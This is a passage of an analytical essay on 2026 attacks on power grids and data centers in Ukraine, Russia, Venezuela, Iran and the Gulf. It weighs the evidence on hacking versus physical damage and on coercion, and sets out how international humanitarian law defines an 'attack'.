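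Ukraine has also attacked power infrastructure. In early February 2026, after Russia ended the pause, Ukrainian forces struck substations in and around the Russian city of Belgorod and in the Bryansk region, seemingly in response, according to ACLED. The strikes caused blackouts and disrupted utilities. Civilians who lose heat in February face the same danger in Belgorod as in Kyiv, and the same law protects them. The UN commission tried to examine the effects of Ukraine's attacks, but Russia refused it access and did not answer its questions, so there is no independent account comparable to the one for Ukraine.

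The damage is large enough for Russian officials to plan around it. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*, reports that officials call the grid stable, but that the energy ministry's draft decree acknowledges that damage from sabotage and "unlawful interference" directly affects electricity and heat output. The minister has also listed mobile generators and stockpiles of equipment.

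### Whether the campaign coerced Ukraine

Ukraine has not surrendered or accepted Russia's territorial demands after more than four years of these attacks. If Russia meant to break the country's will, it has failed so far. Unlike Milosevic, who could accept NATO's terms and stay in power, Ukrainians have little reason to expect that conceding would make them safe. ISW's analysts think Moscow is committed to total victory and the end of Ukrainian sovereignty. A Ukrainian who agrees would see concessions as a step toward that outcome and reject them however long the power cuts lasted.

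Russia has also undermined its own threat. Its attack after the January pause made any promise to stop hard to believe, and each plant it destroys leaves it with less to bargain over. Ukrainian crews partly restore Russia's leverage each time they repair a substation, which may be one reason Russia can continue the attacks for so many winters.

There is some evidence on the other side. Ukraine has repeatedly been willing to accept an energy truce, even though it would have to stop attacking Russian refineries, and it considers those attacks very effective. The bombing of the grid presumably helps explain why Ukraine would make such a significant concession. Russia turned the truce down. Putin may have been holding out for something bigger, and he could still get it in the winter of 2026–27, which Ukraine entered with years of accumulated damage and too few air defense missiles. Vitalii Zaichenko,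 the head of the national grid operator, said in October that the outlook for the winter had worsened.

The campaign may have done more to weaken Ukraine than to persuade it. The war meets one of Griffith's conditions for attacking electricity, because it is a long war of attrition and Ukrainian industry can now draw only limited power. But it does not meet another, because Ukraine gets plenty of outside help, including imported electricity. Oleksandr Danylyuk, a military analyst at the British institute RUSI, told ABC News that Russia's objective is "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization", which is close to a definition of economic war combined with punishment of civilians.

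### How Ukraine changed the way a blackout looks

A government that loses power to an unexplained hack or a few carbon fibers can now look to Ukraine for a recent example of what can follow. Global Rift describes the hacks of 2015 and 2016 as an early signal that Moscow considered Ukraine's electricity a legitimate target. That interpretation relies on hindsight, and there is no evidence that the GRU's hackers were preparing for the missile strikes that came seven years later. But a government deciding how to respond during a blackout may reasonably treat a short outage as a rehearsal or the start of a longer campaign, even without proof and even if the attacker planned nothing further.

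Commanders also have more reason to fear arrest for attacking a power grid. Four senior Russian officers and officials now face international arrest warrants specifically for bombing Ukraine's grid, and nobody had faced such a warrant in this war before 2024. The warrants concern months of destructive winter attacks, so they don't make every power cut a crime. An attacker who wants a brief outage to look different would have to make the difference visible, for instance by avoiding the cold months, leaving repair crews alone and not attacking again the next night.

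The target may also have prepared. Zaichenko advised Ukrainian businesses and households to get their own sources of power, and many had done so long before October 2026. An outage of a few hours makes little impression on people used to twelve, so an attacker who wanted their attention would have to keep the power off longer.

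## Caracas, January 2026: a short blackout during a raid

Parts of Caracas lost power in the early hours of January 3, 2026, as American forces flew in to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American officials later told the *New York Times* that hackers had switched off the city's electricity and let it come back within minutes. If so, most of the city had a shorter power cut than any known filament strike has caused. But photographs and videos show physical damage to at least three substations, and some districts waited much longer for power.

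### What American officials said

Describing the raid at a press conference that day, President Trump said the city's lights were "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026). He did not say what the expertise was.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave more detail about the raid but did not mention electricity. He said that as the helicopters neared the coast, Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies began "layering different effects" to "create a pathway" for them. More than 150 aircraft took part, and some disabled air defenses as the force approached Caracas. The helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 2:01 a.m. local time and were back over the sea with him about two and a half hours later.

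Neither man said that hackers had caused the blackout. Trump later talked about a "Discombobulator", which he called a "secret pulsed energy weapon". According to Security Boulevard's *The Law of Cyberwar is Pretty Discombobulated* (2026), he said it had disabled Venezuelan equipment and hinted that it had affected the capital's grid.

Unnamed officials told the *Times* that the hack left most residents of Caracas without power for only a few minutes, and that the blackout and interference with radar let the helicopters enter the country undetected, according to *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026). The newspaper wrote that the operation showed the United States could use cyberweapons "with powerful and precise effects". The officials also said the hackers had been able to restore the power as well as cut it, according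 to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*.

Even in this account, some neighborhoods near the base where the Americans captured Maduro lost power for much longer. Goodin gives the *Times* figure as three days, while SecurityWeek gives it as up to 36 hours. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated* credits SecurityWeek but says three days, so somebody probably revised the number after publication.

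### Bullet holes at the substations

From January 5, people shared images of bullet holes, wrecked equipment, blown doors and leaking oil at two Caracas substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar. Videos of a third substation, at the Fuerte Tiuna military complex, appeared a week later, some showing fires still burning. For *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, CyberScoop showed the images and videos to grid and military experts, who agreed that the visible damage could have caused the outages without any hacking. The Venezuelan government blamed missiles. Earl Shockley, a former grid operations engineer, pointed to "pretty large .50-caliber bullet holes", and several of the experts thought helicopters and planes had done the damage.

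On January 4, the state power company, Corpoelec, said the attack had severely damaged Panamericana and Escuela Militar and put four transmission lines out of service. Workers had restored supply at five sites, but the company listed more than 40 districts, housing estates and neighborhoods that were still without power, including Fuerte Tiuna and the university district. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm in wars, reproduces the statement in full. Corpoelec had a motive to exaggerate, but residents could easily have checked the list.

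The statement also makes the shortest estimates hard to accept. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate who works with a team in the country, told CyberScoop that there was never a widespread blackout. She said a few areas lost power for minutes and others for "a couple of hours". If Corpoelec's list was accurate, many districts were without power for most of a day. But her account and the lack of social media posts describing darkness across Caracas cast doubt on Trump's claim that the city's lights were "largely" off.

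### What turned off the lights

Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* sets out the case that hacking caused the blackout. The power failed only in selected areas, and videos showed the lights going out at once, without flickering. Several substations had power again within two hours. "If they bombed it, it wouldn't come back on right away," said Gary Barlet, a former cyber operations officer in the US Air Force.

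These signs are weaker evidence than they seem. Destroying a substation also cuts power immediately, and mainly in the areas it serves. Quick restoration shows that some equipment survived, but that equipment may have been at undamaged substations nearby, where relays had tripped and operators could restore service once they found another route for the power.

Goodin, a security journalist at Ars Technica, withheld judgment because the *Times* had not explained how the hackers cut the power, whereas investigators of the Russian hacks in Ukraine had described the malware and the attackers' steps. Goodin also noted the reports of missile damage and the poor state of Venezuela's grid, which could have failed on its own. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices might have flipped switches by hand.

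The Americans may also have used filaments, as some military experts suggested soon after the raid. Louise Marie Hurel writes in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* that the blackout relied on graphite bombs and jamming, and possibly on hacking, but elsewhere she lists the BLU-114/B, the filament canister used on Serbia in 1999, only as a weapon the Americans potentially used. She cites no recovered fibers, which were the clearest physical evidence in Serbia.

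Some writers nonetheless treated the hack as settled, including Zonouz (2026) in the title *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights*. The evidence better fits a combination of hacking and physical attack. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that hackers might have cut the power first so that more missiles would get through to destroy the equipment. Shockley thought the physical damage was meant to stop operators from restoring the power too soon. If he is right, the planners accepted a reversible outage for most of the city but wanted a longer one where their troops were. At Fuerte Tiuna the damage could also have been accidental, since American aircraft were firing to protect the troops on the ground.

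Forensic evidence could settle the matter, and Goodin expects that a hack would have left plenty of it. But Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told Axios that Corpoelec might not have the necessary data. Cyber Command has no incentive to supply the details, and told Axios only that it was "proud to support" the operation.

### Cutting power for a raid or for a bargain

The blackout in Caracas was militarily useful for about as long as the helicopters were over Venezuela. Caine said the planners had layered all their effects "for a single purpose", to get the force into the city while keeping the element of surprise. This was denial in the narrowest sense, because the Americans did not need Maduro to change his mind, and he could not have ended the blackout by conceding anything.

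An attacker who wants to bargain needs almost the opposite kind of power cut. The victim must know who did it and what the attacker wants, and must have time to comply. In a raid, a warning would give away the plan. Quick repairs also don't matter to the attacker once the troops have left, whereas in Serbia they weakened NATO's message. So even if power had returned across Caracas within minutes, that would be little evidence that a short blackout can coerce a government.

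The *Times* account could matter for coercion because hackers who still control a grid's switches might be able to turn the power back on, which an attacker cannot do after scattering filaments. The hackers could offer to restore power in return for a concession. Nobody has reported such an offer in Caracas, and the victim's engineers might remove the need for one by closing the breakers by hand, as Ukraine's did in 2015.

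After the raid, Trump said the United States was ready to launch a second, much larger attack and would keep all its military options until Venezuela had fully met its demands. He also said that what had happened to Maduro could happen to other Venezuelan leaders. Hurel sees the operation as part of a campaign for access to Venezuelan oil, which included the seizure of a tanker in December 2025. Three days after the raid, Trump announced that Venezuela would turn over up to 50 million barrels. But he had not made restoring power conditional on any demand, and Venezuela's government, which had just lost its president, had more to fear than another power cut.

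It is also unclear how much the blackout helped. According to Hurel, the mission depended on disabling air defenses, which the Americans could have done by jamming or bombing whether or not the city had power. Maduro's guards still fired on the arriving helicopters and hit one.

The risk to civilians was greater than the plan for a short outage suggests. Venezuela gets 70 to 80% of its electricity from a single dam, Guri, and has neglected its grid for years. In 2019, a fire on the lines from Guri blacked out most of the country, and reports attributed 26 deaths to the outage. Maduro blamed an American "electromagnetic attack", which most experts dismissed. Hurel notes that a grid in such poor condition is easy to disrupt, but that the effects are harder to contain. Airwars recorded no civilian harm from the strikes on the substations, according to CyberScoop, but that finding may not cover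 patients harmed by the outage.

### Whether a temporary outage is an "attack"

Corpoelec called the strikes a flagrant violation of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Not everyone agreed that this law applied. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the raid as "largely a law enforcement function". A legal analysis in Just Security concluded that the operation was an unlawful use of force and had begun an armed conflict, so humanitarian law applied. The University of Birmingham's *Does IHL apply to the US invasion of Venezuela?* criticizes others for extending that law to situations where it does not belong. The US Justice Department's memo on the operation does little to settle the question because it dealt mainly with domestic law, as Verfassungsblog's *Hypocrisy Implies a Moral Code* points out.

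If humanitarian law applied, shooting up the substations was an attack under any definition, because it destroyed equipment. Lawyers disagree about whether a hack that only turns the power off is also an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The label matters because the ban on excessive civilian harm and most of the detailed precautions cover only attacks, as Biggio and Kastelic (2026) explain in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute. In other operations, commanders must still aim at military objectives and take constant care to spare civilians, but those duties are much looser.

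The best-known attempt to settle the question is the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), written by twenty legal scholars and practitioners led by Michael Schmitt. It does not bind any government. The manual defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about whether loss of function counts as damage. According to *Scenario 28*, published by the CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn, most said it does if physical parts would need replacing. By that test, the rules on attacks would usually not cover disabling a system reversibly.

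Governments are also split. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 that mention the term "attack" in their published positions on cyber operations. Twelve take the broad view that disabling something can be an attack, six require something closer to physical damage, and six leave the question open. These counts depend on interpretation. New Zealand includes "loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", which Biggio and Kastelic take to mean permanent loss, but CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* puts New Zealand among the states with the broad view.

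Israel argues for the narrow view, saying that physical damage has always been part of the definition of an attack, which is why nobody has treated economic sanctions or certain kinds of electronic warfare as attacks. Ireland replies that under that view, hackers could shut down a civilian electricity network without following essential rules that protect civilians. The Irish argument is stronger for electricity, because people's lives depend on it in a way they don't depend on, say, a radio station that an enemy has jammed.

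Foreseeable deaths count under the narrow view too, though, which makes the gap smaller. Several governments, including the American one, say that commanders must consider indirect harm when deciding whether an operation is an attack. CCDCOE gives the example of a hack of an electricity network that cuts power to a hospital and kills intensive-care patients. A planner who expects such deaths would still be bound by the rules on attacks, even if the plan were to restore the power.

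France and Costa Rica both say a temporary, reversible loss of function can be an attack, but they might judge the reported hack in Caracas differently. Costa Rica requires only that the operation disable the system. For temporary effects, France also requires that the other side had to act to restore the system. The outage would meet the French test if Venezuelan engineers had to restore the power, but might not if American hackers restored it. The *Times* account suggests the hackers restored it, but nobody has published proof.

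Biggio and Kastelic apply the two views to an imaginary hack of a power grid that supplies a military data center and a civilian one. Both views treat the hack as an attack if the attacker expects it to cause fires. If the attacker expects it only to stop the computers and delete data, the narrow view does not count it as an attack. Under that view, the commander would not have to weigh the loss to the civilian center against the military gain.

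The law uses a different term, "armed attack", to decide when a state may respond with force in self-defense. Some of the Tallinn experts thought a hack with severe effects on critical infrastructure could qualify even if it destroyed nothing, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*. That question hardly mattered in Caracas, where American troops were already on the ground, but it could matter a great deal after a power cut without a raid.

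### What other governments could learn

Foreign governments could learn from Caracas that the United States would cut power to part of a capital during a raid and boast about it afterward. They could also see that at least some of the damage was physical. CyberScoop warns that calling the whole event a hack could lead utilities to spend too much on digital defenses and too little on protecting substations.

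Rivals could not learn from the raid whether American hackers can turn a city's power off and on at will. The officials who praised the operation's precision had an interest in making it sound impressive, and rivals could not tell which outages the Americans had planned. Success against an old, poorly defended grid would also prove little about a modern one. Hurel thinks China and Russia are studying how the Americans combined their methods, but outsiders have little evidence. The Chinese security company Antiy titled its report *Speculative analysis and correlation study on the cyber operations capability spectrum*.

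The raid also gives governments a new reason to fear a sudden local blackout. Before January 2026, a leader whose capital lost power might have suspected a fault or a warning. Now the leader also has to consider that a raid may be coming, and may move to a bunker or put the army on alert before engineers find the cause. An attacker who wanted only to send a warning would have to say very quickly that no raid was coming, and the other side would have little reason to believe it.

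## Iran, 2026: threats to power plants and brief outages

Eight weeks after the Caracas raid, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Between March and August, President Trump threatened several times to destroy Iran's power plants, then postponed or called off the biggest attacks. Parts of Iran lost electricity after airstrikes, but it is unclear whether the attackers were targeting the grid. Iran hit power and desalination plants in Kuwait and warned that it would black out the whole Gulf.

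The war as a whole had broad aims. American and Israeli leaders openly called for regime change, according to War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026), and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The threats against the power plants came with a narrower demand. Trump wanted Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which it had effectively closed. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas leaves the Persian Gulf through the strait.

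### The March ultimatum

On March 21, Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the strait fully. If it refused, he wrote, the United States would "hit and obliterate" its power plants, "starting with the biggest one first". With less than 12 hours left, he postponed the strikes for five days, citing "very good and productive" talks, according to DW's *Iran's energy sites still on Trump's target list* (2026). Iranian news agencies reported that there had been no contact. Trump later moved the deadline to April 6. The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *US Naval Blockade Against Iran* recounts that Pakistan's prime minister, who was mediating, announced a ceasefire on April 8.

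*Where are Iran's most important power plants?* (Knox, 2026) calls Iran's grid one of the most decentralized in the world. The biggest plant, Damavand, is a gas-fired station about 50 kilometers southeast of Tehran. By one estimate it supplies 43% of the capital's electricity, but it has only about 3% of the country's generating capacity. DW reports that the wider network could absorb its loss, and that a national blackout would require coordinated strikes on many plants, lines, substations and transformers. In Iraq in 1991, by contrast, four plants had more than a quarter of the country's generating capacity.

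Destroying Damavand would therefore have been a poor way to black out Iran, but the damage would have lasted. American analysts in 1991 estimated that repairing a bombed generator hall would take about five years. Attacking substations could have cut off more people for less time. Trump was threatening the plants, so Iran's choice was between opening the strait and losing expensive machinery. The size of the blackout was almost secondary.

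Some commentators wondered whether he meant Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power plant, though it is much smaller than Damavand. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, warned that an attack there would cross the "reddest line" of nuclear safety, because damage to the reactor core could spread radioactive material over a large area.

Iranian officials replied with similar threats. The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said energy and desalination plants in the region would face "irreversible destruction". A spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, threatened information technology systems as well. The IRGC also warned that the strait would stay shut until Iran had rebuilt any power plants it lost.

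That last warning tied how long Iran would retaliate to how long its repairs took. Taken literally, it meant that if a plant restarted the same day, the world's oil buyers would lose very little, but if it was demolished, the strait could stay closed for years. Iran might not have kept to this rule, but its officials evidently saw that lasting damage could justify prolonged retaliation.

### An hour without power in Tehran

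On March 29, while Trump's threat was on hold, parts of Tehran and neighboring Alborz province lost electricity. Iran's state news agency said the outage followed attacks on facilities in the area. Power was largely back within an hour, according to *Tehran briefly loses power after strikes as peace push ramps up* (Sykes and Tarek, 2026).

Iranian sources gave two explanations. The deputy energy minister, Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, said attacks had hit several transmission substations, according to The Express Tribune's *Power outages reported in parts of Iran after attacks on energy infrastructure* (2026). According to other Iranian reports, relayed in Iran International's *East Tehran blackout caused by debris hitting substation* (2026), the cause was fragments that had struck a single substation in the east of the capital. The Iran International article appeared early on March 31, more than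 a day after the first outage, so it may describe a second one, in which case the two explanations do not conflict.

Both could also be true of the same outage. Rajabi Mashhadi said what was hit, which may not have been what the attackers were aiming at. The Israeli military said it had just completed a large wave of strikes on missile factories and storage sites in Tehran, and debris from those strikes or from intercepted missiles could have landed on a substation. Debris is a less convincing explanation for damage at several substations on the same day. A deliberate attack on the grid is therefore plausible but unproven.

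As in Caracas, the quick recovery does not show whether an accident or a deliberate strike cut the power, since operators can sometimes restore it within an hour or two of either.

Whatever the cause, the Iranian government played the outage down. Rajabi Mashhadi told people there was no reason for concern, although the American president had been threatening for eight days to destroy the country's power plants. A government that calls a blackout minor faces less pressure to retaliate, which helps both sides avoid escalation. But playing down a blackout also weakens it as a form of pressure, because even if the attackers meant this one as a warning, few people in Tehran would have known.

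### What Iran admitted in July

In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding that required Iran to make its "best efforts" to ensure safe passage through the strait. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) thinks the two sides understood this clause in fundamentally different ways. Trump expected shipping to return to prewar conditions, while Iran thought the clause confirmed its authority over the strait. Iran attacked ships that used a route it had not approved. On July 11, American forces began bombing Iran every night, and they soon reimposed a naval blockade.

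On July 14, Trump told Fox News that "next week comes the power plants". The United States would "knock out" all of them unless the Iranians "get to the table and negotiate", according to Naharnet's *Trump threatens to hit Iran power plants next week if no deal* (2026). In March he had demanded an open strait. Now Iran could apparently save its power plants by agreeing to talk, which was easier than opening the strait but also easier to do in bad faith.

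Three days later, Iran's Energy Ministry asked people in the southern provinces to use less electricity because those areas faced "extreme heat and attacks on power infrastructure". The Associated Press called this Iran's first acknowledgment of such attacks during the American air campaign, in a story published by The New Indian Express as *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026). Rajabi Mashhadi had said much the same in March, so this was the first acknowledgment only for the July fighting. The ministry did not say whether the attacks had hit power plants, transmission lines or something else.

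Naharnet's *Iran urges citizens to cut electricity use after US strikes* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, attributes the strain on the grid to American strikes on energy infrastructure in the south. But the Institute for the Study of War wrote at the time that there was no available evidence that the United States had targeted Iranian energy infrastructure.

The institute was writing only about the July outages. Its *Iran Update, August 27, 2026* mentions American and Israeli damage to the South Pars gas field. American bombs may also have hit the grid, even though there is no evidence that the Americans targeted it. American forces were attacking bridges, railways and military bases in the same southern provinces, and power lines often run close to such places.

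Al-Manar, the television channel of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, relayed an Iranian news agency's report that an American attack in Khormuj, a town in Bushehr province, had cut power to several areas. The outage could have been a side effect of a recent strike that an Israeli analyst had identified on a missile base of the same name. Heat may have contributed to outages elsewhere, since air conditioners can overload even an undamaged grid. Iranian officials also had reason to blame the enemy for a shortage.

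Iranian officials were more specific about July 17, saying American forces had hit "power facilities and desalination pumps" on a pier near Jask, on the southern coast. A local official said several villages had lost their water supply. Photographs showed a wrecked structure on the pier, but the Institute for the Study of War could not confirm what it had been.

### Kuwait's generators

Iran retaliated before anyone had shown that the United States had deliberately attacked Iran's grid. On July 17, Kuwait's electricity and water ministry said an Iranian attack had damaged several generating units at a power and desalination plant. The Institute for the Study of War suggested that Iran was responding to strikes on its bridges and trying to deter strikes on its energy supply.

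Iran attacked another Kuwaiti power and desalination plant the next day, and satellite images showed smoke over the Shuaiba power station. The institute judged that Iran was probably retaliating for the alleged strike near Jask. The institute's *Iran Update Special Report, July 22, 2026* records that by July 21 the Kuwaiti government was saying Iran had disabled generators at several plants. Iran did not initially acknowledge attacking Kuwait's infrastructure on July 18 and said it had aimed at a radar and a support center on American bases.

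About 90% of Kuwait's drinking water comes from desalination, so an attack on a desalination plant endangers the water supply as well as electricity. When power cuts stopped the pumps in Iraqi and Serbian cities, those cities still had river water. If its desalination plants stop, a Gulf city has only the water in its tanks and whatever it can bring in.

Kuwait hosts American forces but had not threatened Iran's power plants. Iran could not easily reach power stations in the United States, so it attacked those in Kuwait, an American partner that might urge Washington to stop. A power cut may therefore not stay between two governments, because the target may retaliate against a third country.

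### A bridge or a power plant for every ship

Around July 22, Trump wrote that each time Iran fired at a ship in the strait, the United States would bomb and destroy a bridge or a power plant, possibly in Tehran. The Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad quotes the post and the Iranian reply in *Iransk offiser truer med gjengjeldelse dersom USA angriper kraftverk*. Majid Mousavi, who commands the IRGC's missile and drone forces, said Iran would cut off electricity to America's allies if the United States attacked its bridges or power plants. He also promised to retaliate immediately, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Attacks on Iran’s power plants will cut electricity to US allies* (2026).

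Threatening a fixed punishment for each violation has an advantage over setting a deadline, because the target knows what will trigger the punishment and how large it will be. It also commits the country making the threat to act every time. A projectile, probably Iranian, hit the tanker *Gaslog Shanghai* off Oman on July 31. The institute's *Iran Update Special Report, August 1, 2026* lists nothing significant under American military operations, so Trump does not seem to have carried out his threat in that case.

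By then he was considering a much larger attack. On July 28 he had threatened to strike Iran's energy network, and he later said the attack would have been "the biggest attack since World War II". American media reported that the United States and Israel were considering large strikes on energy targets. An IRGC-affiliated news agency published a list of oil fields and other energy sites in Israel and five Arab countries that Iranian missiles could reach.

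Iran also sent private warnings. A Gulf official told Agence France-Presse that Iran had promised to answer any American strike on its power stations by cutting off electricity in one Gulf state after another, and had named many specific targets (Naharnet, *Iran threatened to 'black out' Gulf if US hit power plants*, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 16, 2026* describes a threat Iran made earlier in July to have the Houthis, its allies in Yemen, attack ships at the entrance to the Red Sea.

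Foreign Minister Abbas Araqchi called his Saudi, Qatari and Turkish counterparts and asked Washington's Gulf allies to restrain Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Iran threatens to hit Gulf states if US launches new strikes* (2026), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia then urged Trump to delay and negotiate. On August 2, Trump said he had agreed to cancel the attack, "subject to being able to rapidly make a deal". He cited requests from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and hopes for the talks.

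The sources had reasons to tell the story this way. Iran wanted its warnings to look effective, and Gulf governments wanted credit for preventing a wider war. But Trump himself named the three Gulf states, so their lobbying probably mattered. They lobbied partly because their own power and water supplies were at risk.

### Still waiting in December

The talks had not produced a settlement by late November. Trump told Fox News on November 22 that he was inclined to resume major strikes after the New Year if the talks failed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*. He had not made a final decision, and it was unclear whether the targets would include power plants. The American blockade was still in place, and Iran was still attacking tankers near the strait. Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026), which republishes the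 Institute for the Study of War's analysis, describes Iran as making maximal demands in mid-November while preparing for more fighting.

Iran's power plants were therefore under threat at the start of December, as they had been in March, and the country also had blackouts. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iranian authorities had announced rolling outages, and lists them among the difficulties that led to new protests against the government.

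The war may have helped cause those outages even if no American bomb hit a power plant. Gas-fired plants produce about 85% of Iran's electricity, and airstrikes had damaged the facilities that supply their gas. In August, the Institute for the Study of War judged that most of the new energy projects and repairs Iran planned were unlikely to relieve its energy shortage soon. An attacker that wants to avoid causing a lasting blackout has to spare the fuel supply as well as the generators and the grid.

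### Fibers on a power line

Some reports say the United States also used filament munitions in Iran, but the evidence is poor. The best-documented claim dates from November 16, when the Russian Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika ("Military Chronicle") pointed to a photograph of thin fibers on a high-voltage line, supposedly in the southwestern province of Khuzestan. *В Иране нашли следы американской «бомбы блэкаута»* (2026), from the Russian news site Lenta.ru, announces in its headline that traces of the American "blackout bomb" were found, but the article says only that the fibers may indicate its use. *„Бомбе за нестанак струје“ и у Ирану?* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Serbia, repeats the claim and calls it unconfirmed.

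The photograph is not tied to any particular strike or blackout. Lenta.ru describes what filaments could do to Khuzestan's grid but reports no actual effects. The timing is also odd, because Trump was talking that month about resuming major strikes, so any American fibers had probably been there since earlier in the year. The same Telegram channel had suggested in January that the United States might attack Iran's grid as it had Yugoslavia's, so it may have been quick to identify the fibers as the weapon it expected.

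Thin fibers on a power line could also come from a small drone that trails a long glass cable, through which its pilot steers it. The IRGC was trying to send drones of this type to Hezbollah in July. Nobody has shown that one flew over this line, but a photograph alone could not rule it out.

A laboratory could probably tell the difference, since researchers in Belgrade identified the filaments dropped on Serbia in 1999 as aluminum-coated glass. A recovered canister would be even better evidence, and Iran's government would have had good reason to display either filaments or a canister. American silence proves little, because the United States kept its 1991 filament warhead secret for a year.

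A separate claim that the Americans used filaments in March is even weaker, because it has no traceable source. Iranian accounts of the Tehran outage mention damaged substations and falling fragments, not fibers. The quick recovery is also evidence against filaments, since most of Tehran's lost power was back within an hour, while even experienced Serbian crews needed about four hours to clear a yard. This evidence is not decisive, because operators might have rerouted the electricity while crews were still cleaning.

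### Threatening to demolish and threatening to interrupt

In 1999, NATO's spokesman said the alliance had its finger on Serbia's light switch, implying that the power could come back on. Trump's promise to "obliterate" Iran's power plants suggested lasting damage instead. In July he presented the length of the recovery as a success, saying that if the Americans left then, Iran would need 20 to 25 years to rebuild.

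By Schelling's reasoning, a threat to demolish should be the stronger of the two because it gives the target more to lose. The March ultimatum met several of his conditions, since it contained a clear demand and a deadline, and the plants were still intact. The threat may have had some effect, as the ceasefire came two days after the final deadline, and new talks were due to start the day after Trump canceled the August attack. But Iran was under many other pressures, including the bombing, and it never gave up its claim to control the strait.

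The threat was weak because carrying it out would have brought serious harm to the United States and its partners. Iran could reach the Gulf's power and water plants and had shown in Kuwait that it would attack them. Each postponement gave Iranian leaders another reason to doubt the next threat. As early as March, an Iranian news agency quoted a source who said Tehran had forced Trump to back down.

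A threat to interrupt the power is more believable than a threat to destroy power plants because the attacker risks less by carrying it out. It also puts less pressure on the target, which can wait for repairs. Tehran got through an hour without electricity in March, and by November the authorities were scheduling outages themselves. A brief blackout would probably have had to affect much of the country, or recur often, to influence a government that had survived the killing of its supreme leader.

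Iran might also have responded to a temporary power cut by causing lasting damage. It mostly retaliates with missiles and drones, which break generators, and it has no publicly known filament weapon. Its leaders did distinguish between short and lasting damage when they promised to keep the strait closed until they had rebuilt their power plants. But Mousavi's warning in July covered any attack on a bridge or power plant, and Iran struck Kuwait after an incident on a pier, though outsiders could not confirm that the incident involved electricity. An American planner could not have counted on Iran to check whether its transformers had survived before retaliating.

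A threat to destroy power plants is also hard to combine with a brief outage meant as a limited warning. Once Trump had promised to destroy the plants, Iranian officials had reason to see any outage as the start of that campaign. To make a short blackout look like a limited warning, the United States would have had to say publicly that it had caused the outage, that the equipment was intact and that the larger attack was still on hold. Iran would also have had to believe those statements, and Trump had changed his deadline twice in the previous ten days.

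## Data centers attacked in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia, 2026

Iran also attacked commercial data centers in 2026, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's. A data center is a large building full of computers that companies use to store data, run websites and payment systems, or train AI models. According to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), hackers had attacked data centers for years, but physical attacks were new. The attackers used drones and missiles, and there is no report that any of them tried only to switch a data center off.

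### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In March, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. According to the company's notice to customers, quoted in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026), the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power to AWS equipment. The notice also reported that fire suppression had caused water damage in some cases, which may have ruined computers that the drones missed.

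AWS groups its data centers into "availability zones" (AZs) of one or more sites each, so that customers can keep working in one zone if another fails. The Iranian strikes damaged several zones. On September 15, AWS admitted that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" and that it could not restore some of the data.

Sources differ on how much data was lost. Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, says AWS could not recover data held exclusively at two of the three facilities. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* lists one zone in the UAE and every zone in Bahrain as lost, and says AWS was still trying to recover data from two other Emirati zones six months after the strikes.

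Later attacks probably explain some of the losses in Bahrain. Iranian drones struck the country again in April, and Iran attacked an Amazon site there with missiles on July 21. CNN does not mention the damage in March and dates the first attack on that site to April 30. That date may be wrong, because it is three weeks after the ceasefire announcement.

AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying surviving data. Customers whose only copy was in a wrecked building could not do so.

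Iran had announced these targets early in the war, when the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. After the July attack, Iran said it had struck Amazon again because the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon declined to comment to CNN, and its notices described only the state of its equipment.

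The United States responded by attacking an Iranian data center, according to CNN, which counted at least five data centers attacked by the two sides by early August. The Amazon sites were in the UAE and Bahrain, so Iran could hurt American interests without reaching American territory, as it did by attacking power plants in Kuwait.

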